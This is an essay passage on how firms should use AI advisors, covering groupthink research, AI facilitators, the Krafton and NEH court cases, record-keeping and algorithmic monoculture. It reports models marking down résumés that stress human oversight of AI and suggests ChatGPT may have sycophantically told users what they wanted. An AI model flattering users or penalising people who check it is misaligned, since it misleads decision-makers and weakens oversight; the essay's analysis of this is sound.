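William H. Whyte used the word "groupthink" in *Fortune* in 1952, and Irving Janis developed it into a theory twenty years later. Janis studied foreign policy decisions and argued that close-knit groups suppress doubts to preserve harmony, which leaves them unprepared for their own mistakes. Corporate Board Member's *Beware ‘AI Think’* applies the idea to AI and warns boards that chatbots repeat popular opinion. Its evidence fits this warning poorly, because five chatbots gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same questions.

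The evidence for Janis's theory has the same weakness as the case histories of failed models, because researchers often start from decisions already known to have gone badly. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, add that much groupthink research measures dissent by asking people about it afterwards. Someone who knows that a decision failed may remember less debate than there was. Such studies can show that silence and bad decisions occur together, but not that silence caused the bad decisions.

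### Facts that only one person knows

Experimenters avoid this problem by giving groups a question with a known best answer. In a hidden profile, the facts that everyone has point to the wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that members hold individually. In Stasser and Titus's original 1985 experiment, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, compared with 18% when the facts were divided among them.

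Part of the reason is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of raising it. If all six people in a meeting have read the AI advisor's report, each figure in it has a 1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88% chance of coming up, while the heating element, which only the factory manager knows about, has a 30% chance. People also repeat shared facts more often once someone has raised them, and they prefer to mention facts that support the option they already favour.

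Early experiments gave mixed results on whether disagreement helps groups choose correctly. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, groups that the researchers had tried to split between two wrong options did no better than groups steered toward one (12% chose correctly, against 24%). In a 2002 study by Brodbeck and colleagues, groups whose three members all preferred different options chose correctly 50% of the time, compared with 5% for groups with a lone dissenter and 0% for unanimous groups. However, because there were only three options, one member of each fully divided group favoured the right answer from the start.

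Schulz-Hardt and colleagues removed that complication by giving 135 three-person groups four job candidates to choose from, so all three members could disagree and all be wrong. Groups that began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began with different wrong preferences did significantly better, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively. Groups did better still if one member favoured the best candidate. Disagreement helped as much when one member differed from the other two as when all three differed.

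If everyone consults the same AI advisor before a meeting, they are likely to arrive with a shared preference, the worst of these starting points. This does little harm if the preference is right, but it makes a mistaken preference hard for the group to detect.

### Real dissenters and assigned critics

A common remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the proposal whatever they think of it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real disagreement and describes her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one of them, groups of four sat behind partitions and used computers to discuss compensation for an injured person. Everyone favoured a low award. The messages they received from the others came from a script, in which one member sometimes argued for a high award. Some participants believed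 this was her real opinion, while others read the same words but knew the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate.

After facing the apparently sincere dissenter, people listed thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of the view they already held.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate on a management problem. Participants knew that one advocate believed the argument she was assigned, knew that another disagreed with hers, and did not know what the third thought. Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions. Even the advocate known to believe her argument did not have this effect when she had been asked to make it. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with a role-player because they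 cannot change her mind. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she adds that a majority's power comes from its unanimity, so even a challenger who is wrong frees others to disagree.

These experiments counted individuals' thoughts and solutions and did not test whether groups made better decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews in which devil's advocacy improved group decisions, although the benefit may have come from a more structured discussion. An assigned critic is therefore probably better than none, and a critic who believes the objections is probably better still.

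### AI as critic and facilitator

An AI model told to attack a proposal is an assigned critic, since everyone knows it would defend the proposal just as readily. It may still help group members share what they know. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three strangers a hidden-profile task about hiring a professor. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the online chat and offered a summary, a prompt to a quiet member or a counterargument when it judged that one would help. It did not have the candidates' ratings. It wrote to everyone in half of these groups and to each member privately in the other half.

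All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without AI (33%) and in 26 of 46 (57%) with either kind of facilitator. The facilitator that addressed the whole group also increased the number of private facts members shared about the best candidate from 1.7 to 2.3 out of six, but members still left most of these facts unsaid.

The result is hard to interpret because a group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may have come from winning over a last holdout, not from finding the right answer. That helps when the majority is right, but a board considering a factory closure doesn't know whether it is. An earlier experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), spread 30 facts about three fictional host cities among groups of five. According to Córdova and colleagues,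 AI facilitation in that experiment increased sharing but did not reliably improve accuracy.

People find it harder to disagree with those who outrank them. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Role descriptions led the junior to prefer a bolder option, and the seniors decided whether the junior deserved a bonus. Each group discussed one case without AI and one with it. In some groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments after every eight messages. In others, it also reworded the junior's private objections and posted them as its own, to hide who disagreed.

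Juniors were more satisfied when the AI made only its own counterarguments. When it also passed on the juniors' counterarguments, their sense of safety fell from 4.25 to 3.17 on a seven-point scale, because they watched the group dismiss their views. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Across the experiment, groups chose the seniors' preferred option about 80% of the time. The cases had no right answer, so the juniors' greater satisfaction does not show that the groups made better decisions.

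A pilot by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, also found that AI counterarguments raised satisfaction. Both papers report the same average and spread for juniors' sense of safety with counterarguments, so they probably share participants, and the pilot should not count as a separate confirmation.

Some firms give one model several personalities. Engelland's *Why consensus is not verification* describes two advisors, Adrian and Elara, that a Thomson Reuters architect built on the same model with different priorities. They reached different conclusions about a corporate deal, which can give executives something to argue about. But neither could supply a fact that was missing from both the file and the model's training.

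### Why a firm might drop the second person

The Procter & Gamble experiment shows why independent colleagues may look like an expense. In mid-2024, professionals spent a day developing products for their own business units, alone or in pairs of one commercial and one research specialist. Some had an AI tool based on GPT-4. Experts who did not know who had used AI rated the results. The table shows quality in standard deviations above the average for one person without AI. The figures come from the 2026 journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate*, which covers 791 people.

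| Who did the work | Average quality | Chance of a top-10% proposal |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

Two people working with AI produce proposals that are almost no better on average than those of one person working with AI. The pair is roughly twice as likely to produce an outstanding proposal, though luck could explain that difference (p = 0.06).

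A firm could get much the same benefit by having the two people work separately. If each has a 7.7% chance of producing an outstanding proposal, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.923² ≈ 14.8%. This assumes their successes are independent, which is optimistic because Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI-assisted proposals resembled one another more than unassisted ones did.

Someone also has to recognise the better proposal. Participants produced five ideas, then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with 37% for people using AI and 20% by chance. The journal version suggests that AI "tends to affirm" where a colleague would object, but the experiment did not test that explanation. Simple overconfidence is an unlikely cause, since AI users were less likely than people working alone without AI to expect a top rating. AI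 users' final proposals were still better on average because they had better ideas to choose from.

None of these measures captures what a second person contributes by stopping a bad proposal, so a company that uses average quality to decide how many people to keep will overlook that contribution.

### Models that mark down sceptics

A firm that uses AI to screen applicants or assess staff may also let it influence who gets to object. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the introductions of 566 real résumés without changing the qualifications. The four versions expressed trust in AI, were neutral about it, stressed checking and human oversight, or did not mention AI. Seven models then compared the versions in pairs.

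Six of the seven models chose the neutral version of a candidate over the sceptical one in roughly 73 to 91% of comparisons. They penalised caution about AI more consistently than they rewarded enthusiasm, and Gemini 3 Flash usually preferred neutral candidates to trusting ones. Telling GPT-4o to ignore attitudes toward AI did not remove the penalty. When the models compared different people, differences in qualifications mattered more than attitudes toward AI, so the penalty would mainly affect choices between similarly qualified candidates.

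Mao and colleagues also had GPT-4o simulate company boards with each attitude. The trusting boards approved 86.5% of proposals that contained a fatal flaw, such as an arithmetical contradiction, while the sceptical boards approved 14.9%. Both approved 97.5% of the sound proposals. This is weak evidence about human directors, because the researchers had told the sceptical simulations to emphasise verification and, as would be expected, they caught more errors. The result is more useful for deciding how to prompt a model to check a document. The résumé test is the stronger reason for concern, and a firm can respond to it by keeping its AI advisor out of decisions about who reviews the advisor's work.

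### When overruling makes decisions worse

The strongest objection to protecting dissent is that people may be worse judges than the advisor. In the Kickstarter tournament, combining human rankings with the best model's produced less accurate rankings than the model's alone. Hill cites a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people and AI working together did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone.

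Suppose a decision has two options and the advisor picks the better one 80% of the time. If managers overrule it in one case out of ten, chosen at random, accuracy falls to 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). If wrongly overruling the advisor is as harmful as wrongly following it, overruling helps only when the advisor is wrong in more than half of the cases they overrule. Managers therefore have to find cases in which it fails more than two and a half times as often as usual.

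This is a good reason to limit the right to overrule, but not to discourage objections. An objection that the board reads and rejects leaves the decision unchanged, so it adds no noise. It takes perhaps an hour of someone's time, and the firm can later use the objection to learn whether its people can tell when the advisor is wrong.

The firm should therefore let only the board or a named executive overrule the advisor, and normally only when someone has produced a fact that a colleague can check. But it should require anyone with relevant knowledge who disagrees to record a reasoned objection. Often the best response to a sound objection is to add the missing fact to the file and run the analysis again, which keeps whatever advantage the advisor has and fills the gap in its information.

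### A procedure for the meeting

For a large decision, the appliance maker could proceed as follows:

1. Before anyone sees the advisor's answer, each participant writes down a probability of success, the main reason for it and any relevant fact that others may not know. The chair collects these privately.
2. The chair circulates the list of facts, then the probabilities without names, and only then the advisor's analysis.
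3. The chair names an objector, choosing the person whose written judgment differs most from the advisor's. The objector gets a week, the full file, an analyst's help and a small budget.
4. The objector presents the case in person. Someone without a stake in the outcome checks the disputed facts, and an analyst reruns the advisor with the corrected file.
5. Everyone writes a second probability, with senior people speaking last in the discussion. The board decides, and the secretary logs the advice, the objections and any override.

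Nobody has tested the whole procedure, but research supports parts of it. Nemeth's experiments support choosing someone who already disagrees, and the seniors' habit of ignoring objections relayed by AI is a reason to have that person speak openly. The analyst matters because a suspicion is easier to dismiss than a calculation, as inshore fishers learned in the northern cod case.

Every group in Córdova and colleagues' experiment wrote down its judgments first, yet two-thirds of the groups without AI still failed. The first step therefore asks for private facts as well as opinions. If nobody disagrees with the advisor, the chair can assign a critic or ask another model for the opposing case. This can help find missing facts, but it doesn't show that the recommendation has survived real opposition.

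The meeting is a review of one recommendation. It complements the effective challenge that bank regulators expect, which is a review of the model itself. A meeting would be excessive for a first ranking of 200 acquisition targets, where a short note of any disagreement is enough.

### The factory closure

Six people attend the appliance maker's meeting. Before they see the advisor's report, five of them estimate a 60 to 80% chance that closure will pay for itself within three years. The factory manager estimates 20% and writes that only her plant can make the heating element. The advisor's estimate is 90%, and hers is the furthest from it, so the chair names her as the objector.

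She has an obvious interest, since closure would end her job. The chair pairs her with an engineer from another plant and asks them for evidence that does not depend on her word. A week later they return with a toolmaker's quotation for €8 million.

The quotation alone does not reverse the recommendation, because it is below the €9 million at which closure would miss the target on the advisor's own figures. But closure now has to save €12.7 million a year to meet the target, instead of €10 million. If the advisor's estimates are typically off by €3 million in either direction, and the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of meeting the target falls from 84% to about 54%.

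The board postpones the closure and moves production of the heating element to another plant for a six-month trial. If the quotation had been €1 million, the chance would have been about 81%, and the board could reasonably have closed the factory with the manager's objection on file.

If the factory stays open, nobody will learn whether closing it would have paid off, so the log also includes a smaller forecast that the firm can check:

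| Log entry | Factory closure |
|---|---|
| Advisor's recommendation | Close, with a 90% chance of payback within three years |
| Objection | The file omits tooling for the heating element |
| Evidence | Toolmaker's quotation, checked by an engineer from another plant |
| Decision | Postpone closure and run the trial |
| Forecast to score | Another plant makes the element within six months: advisor 80%, factory manager 30% |
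| Result | To be entered when the trial ends |

If the transfer takes nine months, the advisor's Brier score on that forecast is 0.64 (0.8²) and the manager's is 0.09 (0.3²). One result proves little, but if people record three objections for each of eight decisions a year, the firm will have 24 to score. It may overrule the advisor only once or twice in that time.

Suppose objectors' forecasts beat the advisor's in 15 of 20 unrelated cases. If the two were equally good, objectors would do that well only about 2% of the time, so the board would have grounds to let similar objections delay a decision. If the advisor's forecasts were better in 15 of the 20, the board should make it harder to overrule the advisor but keep recording objections, since a new model or an unfamiliar kind of decision could change whose forecasts are better.

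The firm should not punish people for individual objections that turn out to be wrong. Even a well-calibrated manager will sometimes be wrong, and if she loses a bonus each time, she will stop writing her forecasts down.

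## Keeping responsibility and records with named people

The appliance maker's log records who objected to closing the factory and whose forecasts proved better. If the closure goes badly, the firm will also need to know who made the decision, why, and what the AI advisor had told them. In 2026, two American judges reconstructed decisions in which people had used ChatGPT. In one case, a company used it to help try to escape a payment of up to $250 million. In the other, officials used it while cancelling more than 1,400 research grants. Both judges held the people and organizations responsible, not the chatbot.

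### Krafton's earnout

Krafton, a South Korean video game company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised an earnout of up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. According to the court's opinion, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), the contract left the studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its manager, Ted Gill, in control of operations, including release dates. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct, such as intentional dishonesty.

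Krafton owed nothing until the studio's revenue passed $69.8 million. It then owed $3.12 for each further dollar, up to a cap reached at about $150 million in revenue. In May 2025 Krafton's finance team forecast that releasing an early version of the studio's next game, *Subnautica 2*, in August would trigger a payment of about $192 million. Krafton valued the studio at about $94 million.

Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, had led the purchase and feared looking like a "pushover". On 2 June his head of corporate development, Maria Park, warned him that dismissing the three leaders, even with good cause, probably wouldn't cancel the earnout and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then consulted ChatGPT and complained to Park that its answers also indicated the earnout would be difficult to cancel.

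At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up a task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. He also asked what to do if the negotiations failed. ChatGPT's plan included telling fans that the dispute was about quality, taking control of the studio's publishing rights on the online store Steam, and preparing materials for a legal defence.

Will found that Krafton followed most of this plan over the next month. It posted a message on the studio's website falsely claiming that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the new game. It locked the studio out of Steam, and its lawyers sent the founders a letter of demands. On 1 July Krafton dismissed all three leaders. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early.

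By the trial, Krafton had abandoned that reason and argued instead that the founders had concealed how little they were working and that all three leaders had dishonestly downloaded company files. On 16 March 2026, Will rejected both arguments as pretexts. Krafton had known about the founders' smaller roles and accepted them. The downloads were wrong, but the three leaders made them to protect the studio's work, not to deceive anyone. Will ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill with control over the release, and extended the earnout period by the 258 days since his dismissal. She did not reinstate the founders, who had already handed daily operations to Gill.

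The ruling left damages to a second phase. The two sides kept fighting over the game's early release, which sold 4 million copies, as Parreno (2026) reports in *Subnautica 2 Devs Are Getting Higher Bonuses Than They Were Contractually Obligated*. They then settled, as Holt (2026) reported on 1 July in *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again*. Gill stepped down again, and the game's developers will receive much larger bonuses, according to Wilson in *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit*.

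### What ChatGPT contributed

ChatGPT's answer about the earnout matched Park's warning, and the lawsuit she feared followed within weeks. Kim had two advisors who agreed and were right, so a third would probably not have helped him.

Kim may have kept pressing until ChatGPT gave him what he wanted. Experiments on sycophancy make this plausible, but the evidence is incomplete because Kim deleted the chat. In the court's translation, his message to Park begins "Now, chatgpt starts to answer", which may mean that earlier answers had been more encouraging.

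The later plan doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier answer. A model could suggest ways for Krafton to pressure the people it owed without changing its view of whether the contract let Krafton cancel the earnout. The framing may have done more harm than the persistence, because Kim had stopped asking whether Krafton should act and was asking how. The summary that Will quotes recommends outside consultation but does not warn that seizing the publishing rights might breach the contract. Kim could have tested the plan by describing it in a fresh conversation and asking what a court would probably do if Krafton carried it out.

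It is also unclear how much of the campaign came from ChatGPT. Kim was already considering dismissals when he consulted it. On 4 June, Richard Yoon, the head of strategy, circulated a draft announcement to fans after a discussion with Kim. The Steam lockout is more likely to have come from ChatGPT, but Krafton's staff carried it out and could have refused.

### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is an American agency that funds research, archives and education. Panels of experts and NEH staff normally assess each application. A council of private citizens chosen for their knowledge of the humanities then makes a recommendation, and the NEH's chair decides. Chairs have accepted the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time.

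In March 2025, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending, began reviewing National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants awarded under President Biden. Both were in their twenties, and neither had experience with grants or the humanities. NEH staff had already rated the grants by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding.

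Fox then took grants that the staff had marked "N/A" and looked for reasons to cancel them. He gave ChatGPT a short description of each and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He wanted a yes or no and an explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he later admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither man read the grant applications. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon cites a spreadsheet for these prompts that has 1,162 rows of descriptions.

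ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also answered yes for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, because they offered insight into Jewish thought. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that the two men wanted reasons to cancel grants. That is possible, but the words "at all" in the question could produce many of these answers without such an inference. Suppose that 10% of the grants really promote DEI, and that a question this broad flags all of them along with 30% of the rest. Only 27% of the flagged grants (10 out of 37) would then really promote DEI.

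Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings. About 1,477 grants ended up on the lists to cancel, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. Because the lists also drew on the staff's ratings and DOGE's own choices, 1,477 is not the number of grants ChatGPT flagged.

Nobody told the NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons. On 1 April he asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated reason showed no connection to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them. The standard letter didn't mention DEI, and said the agency was redirecting its money to support the president's agenda.

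### Whose judgment it was

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She called McDonald's signature "a fig leaf" because the official Congress had put in charge of the grants had not made the decision.

The government argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon nevertheless found a free speech violation. She repeatedly wrote that the government classified the grants "using ChatGPT", and she attributed the method to Fox and Cavanaugh even though they admitted they did not understand it. Her reasoning is persuasive because Fox and Cavanaugh chose the question, decided what to do with the answers and overruled the chairman, none of which ChatGPT could do.

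This is a trial court's ruling, and other judges may disagree with parts of it. The government also argued that the case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract disputes with the government. McMahon disagreed, but she acknowledged that the Supreme Court's emergency orders in other grant cases had not set a clear rule.

### Advice or justification

Neither ruling forbids anyone to consult an AI model. Krafton lost because it broke a contract, and would also have lost if a consultant had written the same plan. DOGE would still have lacked authority if people had sorted the grants by hand. A more accurate model would not have solved the free speech problem, since it would only have been better at finding the viewpoints that officials wanted to stop funding. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was not a defendant in either case, so the rulings leave open whether a vendor could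 be liable for bad strategic advice.

The cases are also weak evidence that AI misleads people who sincerely want to know what to do. Kim wanted to avoid the earnout before he opened ChatGPT, and Fox was looking for grants to cancel. One way to tell advice from justification is to ask whether a different answer would have changed the decision. Kim carried on after receiving an unwelcome answer. Fox and Cavanaugh still cancelled the grants after McDonald pointed out that some of the reasons made no sense. They cancelled about 97% of the grants that were either on the lists or spared, so ChatGPT's answers can't have changed the outcome for many of them.

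AI did make justifications much faster to write. At ten minutes each, a person would have needed nearly 200 hours, or about five working weeks, to write reasons for all 1,162 descriptions. A specific written reason used to be some evidence that a person had looked at the case, but it no longer is. This matters when a board sees the reasons in a paper but not the work behind them.

Executives may still start with a goal. The appliance maker's board can reasonably ask its advisor how to close a factory at the lowest cost if someone has separately asked whether to close it and was willing to accept "no" as the answer.

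### Who signs, and for what reasons

The person who signs a decision should have the authority to make it, know how the organization used AI, be able to refuse, and be able to explain the result. McDonald had the legal authority but lacked the rest. When lawyers asked him why DOGE had kept a grant for an encyclopedia of Virginia and cancelled similar ones, he did not know.

A colleague can use that question as a test before a decision takes effect, by picking two similar cases with different outcomes and asking the signer to explain the difference without consulting the advisor. At the appliance maker, the chief operating officer might have to explain why she would close the oldest factory and not the second oldest. She isn't ready to sign if she can only repeat that the advisor ranked the oldest factory last.

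She should also write half a page in her own words giving her main reason, the best objection and the fact that would change her mind. Her reasons can match the advisor's, as long as she believes and can defend them.

The recorded reasons also have to be the real ones. Under a Delaware doctrine called mend the hold, an employer that knew of a ground for dismissal but didn't cite it at the time generally can't rely on it later in court. If the employer discovers misconduct afterwards, it must prove that it would have dismissed the person for that alone. Krafton failed both tests. American courts likewise judge a federal agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time. These rules don't cover every business decision, but a firm that tells its board it is closing a factory because of energy costs, when the real reason is to prepare for a sale, creates the same kind of problem for itself.

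### Directors who rely on advice

Kim told Park that being a pushover would breach his duty as a director. Directors must look after the company's interests, but that duty did not excuse Krafton from keeping its contract. The law also gives directors some protection when they rely on advice that turns out to be wrong.

In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, section 141(e) of the corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers and employees. It also covers reliance on outside advisors if the directors reasonably believe the advice is within the advisor's expertise and if the company chose the advisor with reasonable care. Neither the Krafton case nor the grants case tested whether an AI model could count as such an advisor. A board would have a stronger claim to this protection if a named officer checked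 the model's analysis and presented it as her own report. Records of how the company tested the model would help show that it chose the model with care.

This protection depends on the officer understanding what she presents. In Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), a board had approved the sale of its company after a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive. Delaware's Supreme Court refused to treat the talk as a report the directors could rely on, partly because the chief executive himself did not know the essential terms of the agreement. The court required "good faith, not blind, reliance". An executive who presents an AI recommendation she can't explain puts her board in much the same position.

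Delaware has since allowed companies to shield directors from paying damages for carelessness, so few directors are likely to lose their savings this way. To be protected under Australia's stricter law, directors must make an independent assessment of the advice before relying on it.

### What to keep

For a large decision, the firm should keep the following alongside its log of objections and overrides.

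| Record | What someone can check later | What happened in the two cases |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt and answer, including rejected answers | Whether the wording steered the advice, and how many attempts it took | Kim deleted a relevant chat |
| The material the advisor received | Which facts it lacked | Fox supplied short descriptions instead of applications |
| The model version, instructions and date | Whether someone else can get the same answer | Fox's prompt did not define DEI |
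| Warnings from staff | Whether the decision-maker knew the risks | Park's warning became evidence against Krafton |
| The signer's reasons, written at the time | Whether later explanations match them | Krafton changed its reasons during the lawsuit |

Rejected answers are the easiest to lose, and they can change how much confidence the final answer deserves. Suppose an advisor endorses 80% of sound plans and 20% of unsound ones. A board that begins with even odds should be 80% confident in a plan after one endorsement. But if an executive asks up to five times in fresh conversations, he could show the board only the first endorsement he gets. If the answers are independent, he will get one for almost every sound plan and for 67% of unsound ones (1 − 0.8⁵), so the board should be only about 60% confident. The board cannot tell these two situations apart unless the file includes the rejected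 answers.

The executive who consults the advisor should not control the records. If Kim's chats had been in a company account that he couldn't edit, the court could have seen what he asked. The firm should therefore require people to use such an account for strategic decisions.

A complete record can give an executive's opponents evidence to use against them, so some executives will object to keeping one. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that an executive's direct use of AI may not be privileged, meaning protected from disclosure in court, if it doesn't involve legal advice from a lawyer. Anyone who needs confidential legal advice should therefore start with a lawyer.

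Deleting the record is a poor defence. Kim had shared the takeover plan with Yoon and described ChatGPT's answers in messages to Park, so the court learned the essentials anyway. The title of a memorandum by the lawyers Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, overstates the chats' role, since Will also relied on staff messages, earnout forecasts and Krafton's changing explanations. American courts expect a company to preserve relevant records once it can foresee a lawsuit, and Park had warned of one on 2 June. A judge who finds that someone destroyed records to keep them from the other side may presume that the records were damaging.

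An incomplete record also damages an organization's credibility. In the grants case, the government first produced 27 documents, none of which revealed DOGE's role or the use of ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, it produced about 3,700 more. She concluded that the government had misrepresented the first set as complete.

Full records can help an honest decision-maker too. If the appliance maker's workers sue over the closure, the firm can show that it asked a neutral question, looked into the heating element and considered keeping the plant open.

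The stronger objection is that people will stop asking awkward questions, or ask them on their own phones, if they expect a court to read their prompts. To limit this, the firm can keep full records only for decisions above a set value, such as €5 million, and delete routine chats on a fixed schedule. For the factory, it should keep the file until the time limit for lawsuits has passed and it knows whether the closure paid for itself. If a dispute looks likely before then, its lawyers should suspend all deletion, including of routine chats.

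## When competitors take the same advice

An organization that tests its advisor, protects disagreement and keeps complete records can still lose money because its competitors act on the same advice. Researchers call it a monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that make similar mistakes. A monoculture can hurt the organizations in it even if the shared model is the most accurate one available.

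### Two firms and one ranking

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a model in which two firms each want to hire one candidate. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for every user. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the available candidate it ranks highest.

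The same reasoning applies to acquisitions. Suppose the appliance maker and a rival each plan to buy one of three component makers. One target is worth €10 million more than its price, and the other two are worth their price. Each firm's analysts, working independently, rank the good target first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. An AI advisor ranks it first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The table shows the appliance maker's expected gain.

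| | Rival uses its analysts | Rival uses the AI advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Appliance maker uses its analysts | €4.13m | €3.80m |
| Appliance maker uses the AI advisor | €4.75m | €4.00m |

The appliance maker gains by switching to the advisor whatever the rival does, and the rival faces the same choice. But if both switch, each expects €4.00 million instead of €4.13 million.

The loss comes from the firm that buys second. If the first buyer follows the advisor and picks a wrong target, a second buyer using the same ranking has a 50% chance of getting the good target (0.2/0.4). With its own analysts, it would have a 65% chance (0.5 + 0.3/2), because their errors are independent of the first buyer's. The two firms earn the most in total, €8.55 million, when only one of them uses the advisor. That arrangement doesn't last, because the other firm can earn more by switching to the advisor too.

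The problem disappears if the advisor is accurate enough. If it ranked the good target first 70% of the time and second 20%, two firms sharing it would find that target 90% of the time, compared with 82.5% for two independent teams of analysts. Whether the problem arises also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that it can arise under two fairly natural conditions, but they describe a standard ranking model in which sharing an advisor makes no difference.

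### How large the loss can be

The loss is small in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples. In one case with two firms it is about 4%, and in a case with three firms each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that firms choosing their own advice get at least half the total value that the best allocation of the available advice would produce. In the acquisition example, they get 94% of that value (8.00/8.55).

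This limit holds for any number of firms and sources of advice, provided, roughly, that a ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. An advisor can break that condition by systematically underrating a whole class of options, as AI models may do with unfashionable strategies. The guarantee weakens as the bias grows.

The limit also assumes that no candidate has negative value. A bad acquisition can lose money, and Kleinberg and Raghavan show that when values can be negative, firms sharing an algorithm may lose money overall when better choices of advice would have earned a profit. The limit is therefore less reassuring for a company buying its competitors than for one hiring staff.

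### Who gains from a shared model

Shared models can benefit the people and companies being chosen. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modelled many firms hiring from a large pool of applicants who each prefer some firms to others. With a shared model, an applicant who scores well at one firm scores well at all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. As many people go without a job as when firms judge separately, because the number of jobs is the same.

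The firms do worse, however, and some good applicants lose out. When many firms judge independently and very large errors are rare, a strong applicant underrated by one firm will probably impress another, so the firms together hire almost only the best people. If the firms share a model, that applicant gets only one chance. In the acquisition example, the owner of the top-ranked target would similarly benefit from receiving several offers and perhaps playing the bidders off against each other.

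In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) use such results to argue that critics exaggerate the danger. They point out that people also make correlated errors, and that one system can pool the information that separate advisors would have used. In their simulations of hiring, a shared ranking built by averaging every firm's estimate beat both separate rankings and an ordinary shared one. They doubt that pooling is always practical, since someone would have to collect every firm's judgments, which competitors have obvious reasons not to share.

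Their defence also works best when only one firm can take each option. Two firms can't hire the same person, so one must try somebody further down the list, but ten appliance makers can all enter the same city.

### Getting accurate models to fail on different cases

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study whether a developer with one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. That depends on why the models fail. If the cause is randomness in training, retraining can help. If the data lack the relevant examples, every model trained on them is likely to have the same gap.

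Suppose 1 in 100 past factory closures involved a part that no other plant could make. A dataset of 100 closures has a 37% chance of containing no such case (0.99¹⁰⁰), and training ten models on the same dataset does not lower that chance. With 300 closures, it falls to 5%. Separate data also make shared errors less likely. If a training run gets a particular case wrong 20% of the time, two models trained on independent samples will both get it wrong 4% of the time.

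Cohen and colleagues suggest that, with a fixed amount of data, training two weaker models on separate halves may be safer than using one stronger model twice. Their proofs cover yes-or-no questions, and the result about halves assumes that a perfect rule exists. Cohen and colleagues leave for later work models that share pretrained components, which companies renting an advisor usually use. Switching vendors may not solve the problem, because measured errors also correlate between models from different companies.

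Asking a model to give a different answer from others helps only partly. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave people and 16 language models open questions such as naming a city. When they rewarded participants for giving a different answer from their partner, two people matched 4% of the time, and two copies of the same model matched 27% of the time. The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but picked the same obscure thing. The models did better when told to write a long list and choose from it at random. Naming a city is very different from choosing a strategy, but the result suggests that a firm should not rely on telling its advisor to avoid what rivals will do.

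### The quantitative funds in August 2007

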